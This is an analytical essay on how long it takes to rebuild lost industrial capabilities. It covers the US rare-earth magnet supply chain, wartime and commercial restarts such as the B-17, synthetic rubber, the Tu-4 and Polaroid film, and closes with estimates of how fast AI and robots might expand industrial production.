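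Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with very similar chemistry. Their most contested use is in permanent magnets, which go into car motors, wind turbines, hard drives and guided missiles.

### From ore to magnet

Miners dig up ore that typically contains 2 to 10 per cent rare earths. A mill removes much of the waste rock and leaves a concentrate, in which the rare earths are still mixed together. A separation plant splits the concentrate into individual oxides, and another plant turns the oxides into metal. Manufacturers combine the metal with iron and boron to make an alloy, which they form into magnets.

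Separation is hard because the elements are so alike chemically that one pass barely sorts them, so a plant has to repeat the step many times. It also leaves behind strong acids, heavy metals and radioactive material from the ore. Processing and refining take 22 times as much water and energy as mining, according to EconoFact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?*

The industry divides rare earths into light and heavy elements. Neodymium and praseodymium, two light elements that producers usually sell together as NdPr, give a magnet its strength. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, which are heavy and much scarcer, keep the magnet working when it gets hot, as it does inside a car motor.

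### How the stages closed

From about 1965 to 1985, the United States carried out every stage of rare-earth production, according to GAO's *Rare Earth Materials in the Defense Supply Chain* (2010). Prospectors found the Mountain Pass deposit in California in 1949, and it later supplied most of the world's rare earths.

The industry then moved to China, which EconoFact attributes to high environmental costs in the United States and cheaper competition abroad. Chinese prices did not cover all the costs of mining. In 2019, a Chinese ministry estimated that cleaning up illegal mining sites would cost $5.5 billion.

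The separation plant at Mountain Pass closed in 1998 after regulatory trouble over its wastewater pipeline, and the mine stopped in 2002. In 2003 the magnet maker Magnequench closed its American plant and moved the equipment to China, and the German company Vacuumschmelze closed its magnet operations in Kentucky. Hitachi shut a magnet plant in Michigan in 2005. By 2009 the United States mined no rare earths, and China produced about 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth oxides.

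Few people in government seem to have worried about this at the time. The Navy considered helping to fund Mountain Pass in 2006 but lost interest, according to Live Science's *U.S. Military Supply of Rare Earth Elements Not Secure*.

The rare-earth industry had lost whole stages of production, whereas missile and rocket makers had lost the suppliers of particular parts. Each missing stage made the others harder to restart. Companies that still had equipment for making metal told GAO they would not use it without a steady source of oxides from outside China. The owner of Mountain Pass planned to make oxides by 2012, but might have had to ship them to China for the next stage.

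In April 2010 GAO reported an industry estimate that rebuilding the whole U.S. rare-earth supply chain could take up to 15 years. Officials thought a new mine would take 7 to 15 years to develop once it had funding, largely because of state and federal regulations. A pilot plant that used new technology to make metal would take 2 to 5 years. Foreign companies also held patents on neodymium magnets, and some of those patents would not expire until 2014.

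A trade association of American magnet companies thought the country could re-establish a supply chain much faster, in three to five years, according to IndustryWeek's *Rare Earth Materials Facing Supply Chain Crisis* (2010). The association was campaigning for a law to support its members, so it had a reason to make the job sound achievable.

### Two restarts at Mountain Pass

Later in 2010 China restricted exports to Japan during a trade dispute, and prices soared. The high prices helped Molycorp, which owned Mountain Pass, raise money. It rebuilt the plant and was mining and separating rare earths again by 2012. Prices then collapsed, and the new plant never reached its planned output. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in June 2015, and the mine closed again.

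A new company, MP Materials, bought the site in 2017 and resumed mining within about a year. At first it only mined and concentrated the ore. In 2022 the United States produced 42,500 tonnes of rare earths in concentrate but only 95 tonnes of compounds and metals, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). It exported 45,900 tonnes of ores and compounds that year.

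TipRanks reported that MP made its first separated NdPr in the third quarter of 2023 and had begun trial production of metal by the time it announced this. National output of compounds and metals rose to 800 tonnes in 2023, 4,300 in 2024 and 8,900 in 2025. MP's NdPr output alone rose from 478 tonnes in the third quarter of 2024 to 1,018 tonnes in the same quarter of 2026.

MP next moved into magnets, and started building a factory in Texas in April 2022. By late 2025 it was selling magnet precursors, the materials from which others make magnets, and expected commercial magnet production by the end of the year (Kitco, 2025, *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers*). The magnets still had to pass the customer's tests. In November 2026 MP announced that it had completed this qualification and would start shipping to General Motors before the end of the year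 and to Apple in 2027 (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

Heavy rare-earth processing has taken the longest to rebuild. Mountain Pass ore contains little of these elements, so MP planned to supplement it with material from other companies. During 2025 several American firms made small quantities, but none sustained commercial-scale production, and the United States imported all the heavy rare-earth compounds and metals it used (Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). In August 2025 the Defense Department lent MP $150 million for a heavy separation plant. By November 2026 the first circuits were running, and MP expected to produce dysprosium and terbium at commercial scale by the end of the year. Counting from the loan understates how long this took, because the department had already given MP money for heavy separation in 2022.

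### What had returned after fifteen years

The 15 years in GAO's report ended in April 2025. That month China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and some magnets, and carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan soon warned that they might have to stop production.

| Stage | April 2010 | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | None | 51,000 tonnes in the year | Continuing, with a record first quarter at Mountain Pass |
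| Separated light rare earths | A little, from old stockpiles | 721 tonnes of NdPr at MP in the third quarter | 1,018 tonnes of NdPr at MP in the third quarter |
| Separated heavy rare earths | No significant source at Mountain Pass | Small quantities | First MP circuits running, commercial scale due by the end of the year |
| Metal | None | MP selling magnet precursors | MP using more of its output for its own magnets |
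| Neodymium magnets | None | MP's commercial production due by the end of the year | MP's magnets qualified, first shipments due by the end of the year |

Mining had recovered by 2025, when the United States was the world's second-largest producer after China, which mined 270,000 tonnes (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Light separation had returned too, though domestic compounds and metals covered only a third of American consumption. Production of metal and magnets had barely begun, and heavy separation had not reached commercial scale. GAO's estimate that rebuilding would take at most 15 years was therefore too optimistic for the whole chain.

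Once somebody was paying for it, each stage took roughly as long as the three to five years the trade association had predicted, or slightly longer. Light separation took between five and six years from the reopening of the mine, using some of the plant Molycorp had left. If MP ships its magnets on schedule, its Texas factory will have taken a little over four and a half years from the start of construction to the first sale. The prediction looks further off when measured from 2010, but for much of the following period nobody was trying to rebuild the later stages. Mountain Pass lay idle after the bankruptcy and then sold concentrate to China.

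Newer estimates are not much shorter than GAO's. After the April 2025 controls, EconoFact estimated that rebuilding refining and processing would take another 10 to 15 years, and elsewhere it estimated 15 to 20 years for the whole supply chain. It said the United States had rebuilt only mining and concentration since 2010, but MP was already making oxides by then. MP's progress since then also suggests that 10 years is too long an estimate for a first commercial batch of heavy oxides or magnets.

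The estimate is more plausible for supplying the whole country. EconoFact expected the Texas factory to make about 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year, while China made 240,000 tonnes in 2023. MP expects its magnet sales to stay modest until the second half of 2027. The estimates differ partly because some cover the time until the first accepted unit and others cover the time until output is large enough to replace imports.

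Measures of import dependence can also be misleading. American output of rare-earth compounds and metals doubled in 2025, yet net imports rose from 53 to 67 per cent of consumption because manufacturers imported far more low-value material. The imports weighed 169 per cent more than in 2024 but cost slightly less in total.

### How much was know-how?

In 2010 GAO judged that the United States still had the expertise to turn oxides into metal and lacked only the factories. That fits what happened later, since MP did not have to rediscover a forgotten process or find a missing impurity, as was necessary with Fogbank.

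Running a large plant steadily is a different skill, which MP apparently had to learn. Its NdPr output was still climbing three years after the first batch, and in late 2026 it reached its highest monthly rates only for parts of a quarter. Michael Rosenthal, MP's chief operating officer, warned that a minor disruption in a separation circuit can have effects lasting several weeks. If adjustments also take weeks to show results, operators can learn from only a limited number each year, however well they understand the chemistry.

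Newer separation methods face a similar problem. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that several have worked well in pilot plants but have not yet been proven at industrial scale, where the ore varies and the plant has to run continuously.

China has tried to keep its rare-earth expertise in the country. In December 2023 it banned the export of separation technology and some magnet-making technology. In October 2025 it also barred skilled Chinese nationals and proprietary technology from going to foreign projects, according to CSIS. It suspended the October measures a few weeks later as part of a trade deal, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The suspended measures include controls on some processing technology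 and equipment (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)).

These limits came too late to explain why the United States had no magnet industry in 2015 or 2020. The Chinese government evidently thinks experience in running magnet plants is worth protecting. The limits could matter more from now on, because dozens of companies are planning plants at the same time and few people outside China have run one.

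### The magnet plant in Narva

A plant in Estonia shows how quickly an owner that already has that experience can build. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, started building a magnet factory in Narva in July 2023 (Argus Media, *Magnequench starts building Estonia RE magnet plant*, 2023) and opened it on 19 September 2025, about 26 months later. Magnetics Magazine's *Neo Performance Materials Opens State-of-the-Art Permanent Magnet Facility in Europe* reports Neo's own figure of 500 days, so the company must have counted from a later start or to an earlier finish.

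The factory cost €75 million, of which the European Union paid €14 million, and it employed about 80 people when it opened (Lobina, 2025, *In Estonia, a new rare-earth magnet plant powers Europe's green transition*). Its planned first-phase output was 2,000 tonnes a year, twice the figure EconoFact gave for Texas.

Neo already had 30 years in the industry and businesses in China and South Korea, so its staff knew what machines a magnet factory needs and how to run them. Its Magnequench division, which built the plant, had closed its American factory in 2003 and sent the equipment to China. The company kept the know-how after that move and could take it elsewhere when it had a reason to.

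Neo also had raw material close by, from a separation plant it owns in Sillamäe, a short distance to the west. The plant began in the Soviet era as a uranium works. Some of Neo's other supplies came from the Australian miner Lynas (Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *In conversation with NEO Performance Materials CEO and President Rahim Suleman*). According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Neo had signed five- to seven-year supply contracts with customers, and the car-parts maker Bosch had reserved a significant share of the output.

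One of the plant's engineers, Zorjana Mural, wrote a doctoral thesis on permanent magnets but went to work in oil and gas because she saw no prospect of a magnet job in Estonia. She returned to magnets in 2023, when Neo started hiring. A survey of Estonian industry in 2022 would probably have missed her skill because no employer was using it.

The 26 months end before the first accepted unit, so they are not a recovery time. Project Blue's *Neo Performance Materials opens Narva NdFeB magnet production facility* (2025) describes the opening as the start of commissioning, with commercial-scale production to follow from 2026. On opening day the factory was making samples for carmakers to test.

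### Permits and qualification

Permits are a serious obstacle for new sites. According to EconoFact, it takes on average 7 to 10 years to permit and license a smelting or refining project in the United States, and 29 years to develop a new mine. These figures are much less relevant to Mountain Pass, where both restarts used an existing mine. A pipeline dispute helped to close its separation plant in 1998, but regulation did not stop Molycorp from reopening it or cause the company's bankruptcy. Environmental rules probably did more damage by raising costs, which made American producers vulnerable whenever Chinese prices fell.

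MP's experience suggests that qualification can take about a year. That is less time than a mining permit takes, but it comes after the company has paid for the factory and hired the staff. Ryan Corbett, MP's finance chief, expects customers to switch gradually even after qualification, as they use up existing supplies and fit the new magnets into one vehicle programme or factory at a time. A carmaker has little reason to hurry if its current magnets work and it can still get them reliably.

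### Prices

Investors were already worried in 2010 that Chinese producers would undercut any American competitor, GAO found. Molycorp's bankruptcy proved them right. The simplest version of the market explanation is that American output should rise when prices are high and fall when they are low, but that is not what Johnston's figures show:

| Year | Average NdPr price per kilogram | US output of compounds and metals |
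|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $92 | 120 tonnes |
| 2022 | $124 | 95 tonnes |
| 2023 | $75 | 800 tonnes |
| 2024 | $55 | 4,300 tonnes |
| 2025 | $69 | 8,900 tonnes |

Output rose sharply just as the price fell by more than half, probably because of the delay between deciding to build a plant and producing anything. MP had committed to separation before the slump, and by 2023 it made more sense to run the plant at a loss than to abandon it. In the third quarter of 2024 it sold NdPr for $47 a kilogram (Argus Media's *MP ups NdPr oxide and REO output in 3Q*). Low prices do more harm to plans for new plants, which do not appear in production statistics.

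The American response to the 2025 controls is a better test. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of MP's shares and guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its NdPr for ten years, twice the average market price in 2024. The department also promised to buy all the magnets from MP's second, larger factory, 10X, for ten years. MP then raised $1 billion from private lenders. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in federal commitments to rare-earth projects.

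This money changed companies' behaviour, as would be expected if price had held the industry back. MP stopped selling to Chinese customers, even though its losses widened until the guarantee took effect in October 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the guarantee brought in $42.3 million, according to MP Materials (2026). MP's main business, mining and separation, reported adjusted earnings of $36.7 million before interest, tax and depreciation. At market prices alone it would have lost money on the same measure, despite having working equipment, trained staff, willing buyers and record NdPr output.

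The division has since become less dependent on the guarantee. NdPr rose to $123 a kilogram during 2026, its highest since July 2022, although an analyst quoted in *Rare earths surge above price floor given to MP Materials* expected the rise to be temporary. By the autumn MP was getting about $100 a kilogram and expected the government to add only about $8 in the last quarter of the year.

The money did not noticeably speed up growth at the existing plant. MP's NdPr output grew by 51 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, before the guarantee began, and by 41 per cent in the year after. New plants are also slow to build. MP plans to commission 10X in late 2028, more than three years after the deal, even though the government has promised to buy everything the plant makes. Production of samarium and gadolinium, two more of the elements China restricted in April 2025, should begin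 at Mountain Pass in the first half of 2028.

Japan's experience also supports the market explanation. Its government has backed rare-earth projects abroad since 2011, including a $250 million investment in Lynas. Lynas survived the same slump that Molycorp went through, and in May 2025 its Malaysian plant became the first outside China to produce dysprosium oxide commercially. Lynas had other advantages, including one of the richest deposits in the world, so the funding alone doesn't explain its success. Even with long-term government support, Lynas took about 14 years to start separating heavy rare earths commercially.

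Chinese export controls alone are a poor substitute for that kind of support. They raise prices outside China while they last, but the Chinese government can lift them at any time, and its latest extension of the truce runs for two months. A company deciding whether to spend three years building a factory needs to know what its product will sell for once the factory opens. In 2010 Molycorp invested in the expectation that the high prices created by Chinese policy would last, but they fell.

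Industry executives disagree about how many new plants could manage without help. James Litinsky, who runs MP, said in 2025 that most competing projects "simply will not work at virtually any price". Neo's chief executive, Rahim Suleman, considers the extra cost of making magnets in Estonia rather than China tolerable. Litinsky has an interest in discouraging rivals and Suleman in reassuring customers, but they are also describing different kinds of project. Many of the rival projects depend on undeveloped mines, while Neo added a factory to a supply chain it already had.

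Companies outside China have announced enough plants to make 58,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year by 2028, but S&P Global (2026) forecasts that they will produce only 27,000 tonnes that year, because plants take time to commission and many won't get enough raw material. That would leave buyers outside China about 25,000 tonnes short of what they need.

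## Capabilities that were built, copied or revived quickly

People write about slow restarts of industrial capabilities more often than quick ones, so the published cases may overstate how long rebuilding usually takes. Fogbank took about eight years to recover, the first accepted pits at Los Alamos took eleven, and the first Astute submarine took thirteen, which could suggest that a decade or so is typical.

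A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the average. Suppose 100 organisations restart a product, and 90 take two years while 10 take twelve. The true average is three years. If investigators write up eight of the slow restarts but only nine of the quick ones, the published average is nearly seven years.

Spectacular successes also attract attention, especially in wartime. Rockoff (2025) reviews a book by the economist Alexander Field that attacks the frequent claim that American industry performed "production miracles" in the Second World War. Rockoff finds the attack persuasive. The record therefore probably has too many triumphs and failures, and too few ordinary restarts. Three well-documented quick programmes date from the 1940s, and a fourth, the revival of Polaroid film, began in 2008.

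### The B-17 bomber

In July 1940 the US War Department told Boeing that it intended to buy 512 B-17E bombers. Boeing delivered the first five from its Seattle plant in September 1941, fourteen months later. It delivered 100 in July 1942 and reached its peak of 362 a month in March 1944.

Boeing had a head start because it had already built about 50 earlier B-17s and had begun enlarging the plant two months before the order. But it had never built any aircraft in quantity, and the new version made about three-quarters of its tools obsolete. During the war, Boeing spent $17.4 million on buildings and equipment and made about 70,000 dies and jigs.

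The first five planes took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, but by August 1944 a plane took 15,316. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina rules out several likely causes of this fall. Boeing had most of its equipment by May 1942, in a plant designed for 75 planes a month, so new machines explain little of the later improvement. The workers had not become more skilled either. Many of the craftsmen who built the early planes had enlisted or become supervisors, and Boeing hired whoever it could find. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, so the plant was most productive when most of its workers had been in a factory for only a year or two.

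Mishina credits the way managers organised production. They divided each plane into more and more subassemblies, so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. Templates and illustrated instructions reduced the number of badly fitting parts, which assembly workers had spent much of their time correcting. The time a plane spent in the building fell from about six weeks in late 1942 to two weeks in 1944. Levitt and colleagues similarly found that most of the knowledge at the car plant belonged to the organisation rather than to individual workers.

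The study also replaces the usual learning curve with a different equation. For a given amount of equipment per worker:

Labour per plane is proportional to X^−0.27 × Z^−0.52

Each time the Boeing plant doubled its record monthly output, labour per plane fell by about 30 per cent, not counting the saving from the higher rate of production itself. According to this explanation, managers learned by solving the problems that came with each new rate, and repeating work at an old rate taught them little.

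The equation explains why labour rose again to 21,357 hours per plane in December 1944, when output had fallen back to 100 planes. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because Boeing's cumulative output was still growing. But X and Z were almost equal while production was expanding, so their effects can be told apart only in data from the last few months. By then the plant was also converting to the larger B-29, which may have disrupted the work.

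Unlike some Liberty shipyards, Boeing does not seem to have gained speed by lowering quality. Army inspectors checked the planes before accepting them, and Mishina found no reports of quality problems.

Ford was much slower with a similar aircraft. At Willow Run in Michigan, it built the B-24, another company's proven bomber, for the same customer in the same war. Ford installed heavy permanent tooling and conveyors designed for a high, fixed rate of output. Getting every detail working took so long that the war ended before the plant reached peak capacity.

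### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut the United States off from 97 per cent of its natural rubber supply. The government replaced most of it with GR-S, a synthetic rubber made from styrene and the gas butadiene. Only styrene was already on sale. According to the polymer-science website PSLC, American plants made about 3,700 tons of GR-S in 1942, 182,000 in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944.

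The programme's start date is debatable. Oil and rubber companies had been proposing plants since 1939, but Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending agencies, thought they would be a waste of money. In May 1941 Jones agreed to plants that would make 40,000 tons a year, and after Pearl Harbor that December the target rose in stages to 800,000.

Construction of the largest rubber plant began at Institute, West Virginia, in August 1942. Nearly 7,000 builders worked twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week, and the plant shipped its first rubber on 31 March 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. That was less than eight months after construction began, about 16 months after Pearl Harbor and 22 months after Jones agreed to the first large plants. National output caught up with demand in the second quarter of 1944. In spring 1941, Frank Howard, an executive at Standard Oil of New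 Jersey, had predicted that large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months, which was about right counting from Pearl Harbor.

The German company IG Farben had already developed this type of rubber in 1929, and Standard Oil held the American patents. American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* describes how the government removed most of the commercial obstacles. It exempted the companies from antitrust law so that they could pool their patents, paid for nearly all the 51 plants, leased them to operators for a dollar a year and agreed to buy the rubber. The companies also standardised their factory plans. Several firms built plants at once, and Firestone claimed to have made rubber in Louisiana 24 hours before the plant at Institute did (Time's *Here Comes Synthetic*).

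Butadiene was the bottleneck, and the government backed two ways of making it. Planners favoured petroleum, which they expected to be cheaper but which required untried processes. Plants that used alcohol were simpler to build. All three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants opened in 1944 and produced less than theirs. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied about three-quarters of the country's butadiene.

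These figures come from *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026), which argues that people have "uncritically lionized" the programme. The government had promised 400,000 tons of GR-S for 1943 and got less than half. GR-S was also a poor substitute for natural rubber. Most products needed a blend of the two, and some could not use GR-S at all. Making tyres from the blend took up to a third more labour. The country managed by drawing down its stockpile of natural rubber and imposing a speed limit of 35 miles per hour to save tyres.

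The speed was also expensive. The plants cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run. Field estimates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about a third as much. Alcohol was the quicker route to butadiene, but in 1945 butadiene from alcohol still cost 41 cents a pound, against 10.5 cents for butadiene from petroleum.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

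From July 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, and a fourth crashed there. The country had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s but had concentrated on smaller aircraft during the war. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. The first copy, the Tu-4, left the Kazan factory 20 months later, on 28 February 1947, and flew in May.

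Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev's engineers copied the B-29. They took one aircraft apart, kept another intact for reference and flew the third to gather data and train crews. They measured, weighed and photographed every piece and identified its materials. Suppliers lobbied to use their own parts, but Tupolev insisted on the American designs because changing one part could force changes in others.

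An exact copy was still impossible because Soviet mills worked in metric units and could not roll aluminium to American thicknesses. Engineers had to decide for each part whether to use slightly thicker or thinner sheet, and they kept the plane's weight within one per cent of the target. They used a Soviet-designed engine, which they had only because the industry had built American engines under licence for years.

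The engineers could see from the captured planes what to make, but the factories had to work out how to make it. NASA's engineers had a similar advantage when they scanned the F-1 engine, but they had no budget to build one. Tupolev, by contrast, could call on scores of design bureaux and hundreds of factories, and the project was the most expensive in Soviet aviation up to that time. Staff at Kazan worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Fear was also a factor, since Tupolev had spent years as a political prisoner and the head of the secret police enforced the deadline.

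The 20 months end when the first plane left the factory. The air force accepted the plane later, because the first 20 went into official tests. Large-scale production took even longer. Nuclear Companion's *Tupolev Tu-4 production* gives Kazan's peak output as 15 planes a month, and a second factory did not fly its first Tu-4 until February 1949. By 1950 more than 270 were in service.

### Polaroid film

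Polaroid stopped making instant film in June 2008. That October a group of enthusiasts and former employees launched the Impossible Project to revive it. They leased the last factory, at Enschede in the Netherlands, and bought its machines. Technologist's *The Impossible Project* puts the combined price at €180,000. Ten experienced Polaroid staff joined them. They announced their first film on 22 March 2010, after 17 months of development (Cut Out + Keep's *Impossible Project*).

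The machines still ran, but the group had no rights to the original formula, and many of the custom chemicals were no longer available. Polaroid had closed its own chemical plants before the film factory. The group therefore decided at the start to develop a new film for the old cameras, according to its statement in *The Impossible Project* (Make:, 2009).

The early film took more than an hour to develop, and its quality was unreliable. In 2012 only 10 per cent of customers bought it again, according to Amateur Photographer's *Impossible Project's HQ in Berlin, Germany*, and a new chief executive later stopped production for six weeks. The company also brought in Stephen Herchen, who had worked at Polaroid for 28 years. The chief executive called his arrival a turning point, though Herchen credited the existing team with the earlier improvement. In about 2014 colour prints still took 40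 minutes to develop. The next year the company sold more than a million packs of film, and in 2017 the group took over Polaroid.

In 2025 Andrew Billen, Polaroid's head of film manufacturing, said the film was still not as good as the old Polaroid film. By then the company had the original recipe (Digital Camera World's *Polaroid factory tour reveals the “insanely complex” process behind instant film*), but it could not simply follow it, because some ingredients had been designed specially for the film and the old methods were worse for the environment. Nearly 140 people worked at the factory, some on machines from the 1970s (PetaPixel's *A Look Inside Polaroid’s Only Film Factory on Earth* (2025)). Batches still vary, but Billen says they always did, so the variation is not a sign of lost knowledge (PetaPixel's *Inside the Only Polaroid Factory in the World* (2026)).

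Polaroid's recovery time depends on the standard the new film has to meet. The first customers were willing to buy it after 17 months, but it still did not match the old film after more than 16 years. Edwin Land, Polaroid's founder, had needed 15 years to perfect the original colour process, according to Hagley's *Impossible Project* (2016). By contrast, NNSA could not have put an inferior Fogbank into warheads and then improved it over the next decade.

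### Which conditions go with speed

| Condition | B-17 | Synthetic rubber | Tu-4 | Polaroid film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working example to copy | Boeing's own earlier B-17s | German process, small American plants | Three intact B-29s | Old film and cameras |
| Experienced people | A small core of craftsmen | Staff of oil, chemical and rubber firms | A whole aircraft industry | Ten former employees |
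| Existing plant to convert | Yes, greatly enlarged | Very little, apart from distilleries that made alcohol | Yes | Yes, but no chemical plants |
| Guaranteed demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though many people still owned the cameras |
| Parallel attempts | Two other firms later built it under licence | Several firms, two routes to butadiene | Tupolev's own bomber design, which was late | None known |
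| Tolerance of defects or waived rules | Little sign of either | Inferior rubber, antitrust exemption | Soviet engines and guns allowed | Slow, unreliable film |

All four programmes had something to copy and people who knew related work. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's point that people work more confidently on a task they know is feasible. The other conditions varied, and Polaroid's revival shows that a product can return quickly without a guaranteed buyer.

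Conditions that all the quick programmes shared may also be common among slow ones, so the slow cases need the same treatment:

| Programme | Length of closure | People still available | Plant still available | Urgency | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17E | None | Small skilled core | Yes | War | 14 months |
| Polaroid film | 4 months | Ten former employees | Most of it | Commercial | 17 months to an inferior film |
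| Tu-4 | None, a new product | Whole aircraft industry | Yes | Stalin's deadline | 20 months to leave the factory |
| Synthetic rubber | None, a new industry | Staff of related firms | Small plants only | War | 22 months to the first shipment from Institute |
| Stinger missile | None, but about 18 years without an American order | Some, plus retirees | Small working line | War in Ukraine | About 4 years, planned |
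| Plutonium-238 | 23 years | Small laboratory team | Reactors | Low | About 4 years to a demonstration batch |
| Fogbank | About 10 years | Very few | Pilot plant | Low until 2007 | About 8 years |
| Warhead pits | 7 years | Los Alamos staff | Laboratory building | Low | About 11 years |
| Astute submarine | None at the yard, but a long gap in design | Few designers | Yes | Moderate | About 13 years |

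The quick programmes are good evidence that a country can expand or copy an industry fast. But none of them followed a long closure, so they don't show that money and urgency can make up for a workforce that has retired. Rocketdyne said it restarted its Delta engine after 21 years, which would be a better test, but it did not say how long the restart took.

Urgency alone is evidently not enough to revive a capability quickly, since the Stinger restart was slow despite a war. Raytheon had to replace electronics that nobody sold any more, whereas Boeing was building a current product and Tupolev could order factories to make whatever was missing.

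The conditions are hard to separate further with nine cases, because they tend to occur together. The wartime programmes had generous funding, a committed buyer and long working hours, while most of the slow ones made nuclear products under strict safety rules. Comparisons within the same war are more informative. Alcohol plants were producing in quantity before petroleum plants, and Boeing reached its peak while Ford was still working up to capacity. In each pair, both producers had the same impatient customer, and the one with simpler or more adaptable equipment was faster. The alcohol plants had a further advantage, because the petroleum plants competed with aviation fuel for materials.

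The quick times also cover only the first unit. Volume production took several years, even in wartime. Boeing reached peak output 44 months after the order, and synthetic rubber production met demand about three years after the first large commitment.

The four quick recovery times average about 18 months, but that figure is useless as a forecast because the programmes were chosen for being quick. Adding the slow cases does not fix this, since they were chosen for being slow. One quick case is enough to disprove a rule that rebuilding always takes a decade, but it does not show how often restarts will be quick. A reliable average would have to come from a list of restarts chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, such as every restart contract a defence ministry signed in a given year.

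## The case that AI could build new industry quickly, and the objection from lost know-how

Human engineers and managers ran both the quick programmes and the slow ones. Several researchers argue that once AI can do the work of these engineers and managers, physical production could grow much faster than it did even in wartime. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make one version of this argument in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published by the research group Forethought in May 2025. An industrial explosion is the proposed runaway growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots to replace those workers and build more robots, and eventually very small machines to copy themselves faster than any factory could.

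### Ten times the output from human workers

In the first stage, manual workers would wear phones or other sensors, so that an AI could watch the work and give advice as it happened. AI would also improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better individual work | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
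| Better-run firms | About 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could move to manual work |

The product is 12, which they round to about ten.

Advice could close some of the gap between average and excellent workers. An AI watching through a camera could tell a novice baker when to stop kneading, so the baker would need less judgement. But a welder would still need practice to develop a steady hand.

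The gain from better-run firms has more support in industrial history. Boeing's B-17 plant cut labour per plane by almost 90 per cent in three years, mainly by organising the work better, even though its workers were becoming less experienced. But Boeing started with the first few planes of a new version, when there was most to gain, whereas an established factory has already made many of the easy improvements.

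The last factor looks too high for the world as a whole, because manual workers already outnumber the office staff who might join them. The new workers would also need materials and machines, though they could work extra shifts on existing machines.

Even if all three factors are right, they give the size of the increase but not its speed. Davidson and Hadshar expect the increase within a few years but do not estimate how long firms would take to adopt the system. They say only that this would depend on human factors such as adaptability and regulation.

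### A doubling every year

There is a limit to how efficient human workers can become, so growth beyond it would need robots to replace them. If robots and automated factories can make everything needed to build more of themselves, growth compounds and can be measured by its doubling time. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, the stock could at first double in about a year.

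Their preferred method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value:

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If manufacturers made nothing but factories and equipment, they could produce as much as they already have in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI control might cut this time by a factor of two to four, and that running factories day and night would make up for the labour costs left out of the calculation. They conclude that a doubling would take roughly a year or less. A weakness of this method is that it counts a dollar of biscuits the same as a dollar of machine tools.

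They give less weight to a second method, which asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots in five months, builders would have to put up new factories in weeks. They raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years to allow for this, then lower it to about one year because AI labour would be cheap. They end their appendix with a more cautious estimate of the initial doubling time, "a few years, rather than months or decades".

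Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was strong. But those industries could draw on much larger ones for glass, steel and electricity. An industrial explosion would have to double the output of those suppliers as well.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accounts for suppliers using input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. In an economy with a single product, if 100 machines make 60 more in a year, after replacing any that wear out, the stock doubles in about a year and a half. A real economy also needs steel, power, motors and much else, so Binder looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow together as fast as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this mix.

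Using 2017 data on 402 American industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year if it reinvested all of it. With construction delays, doubling would still take less than two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

Today's economy could not grow like this at once, because it makes many consumer goods and few of the machines needed for expansion. In a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates how long the change would take if people went on consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metals double within months, but electricity and other utilities are slower:

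| Utilities output compared with today | Machines used as much as now | Machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The times in the table are counted from when AI and robots can do all human work, on the assumption that new plant starts producing immediately. If new plant takes half a year to build and half of all output goes to consumption, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, even with machines running day and night.

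Input-output tables are good evidence about materials and machines but poor evidence about know-how. As the third part of the series notes, the first two parts hold production methods fixed, so the model contains only processes that American industry already used in 2017. The growth it models is therefore more like Boeing expanding its B-17 line than NNSA trying to recover the lost process for making Fogbank.

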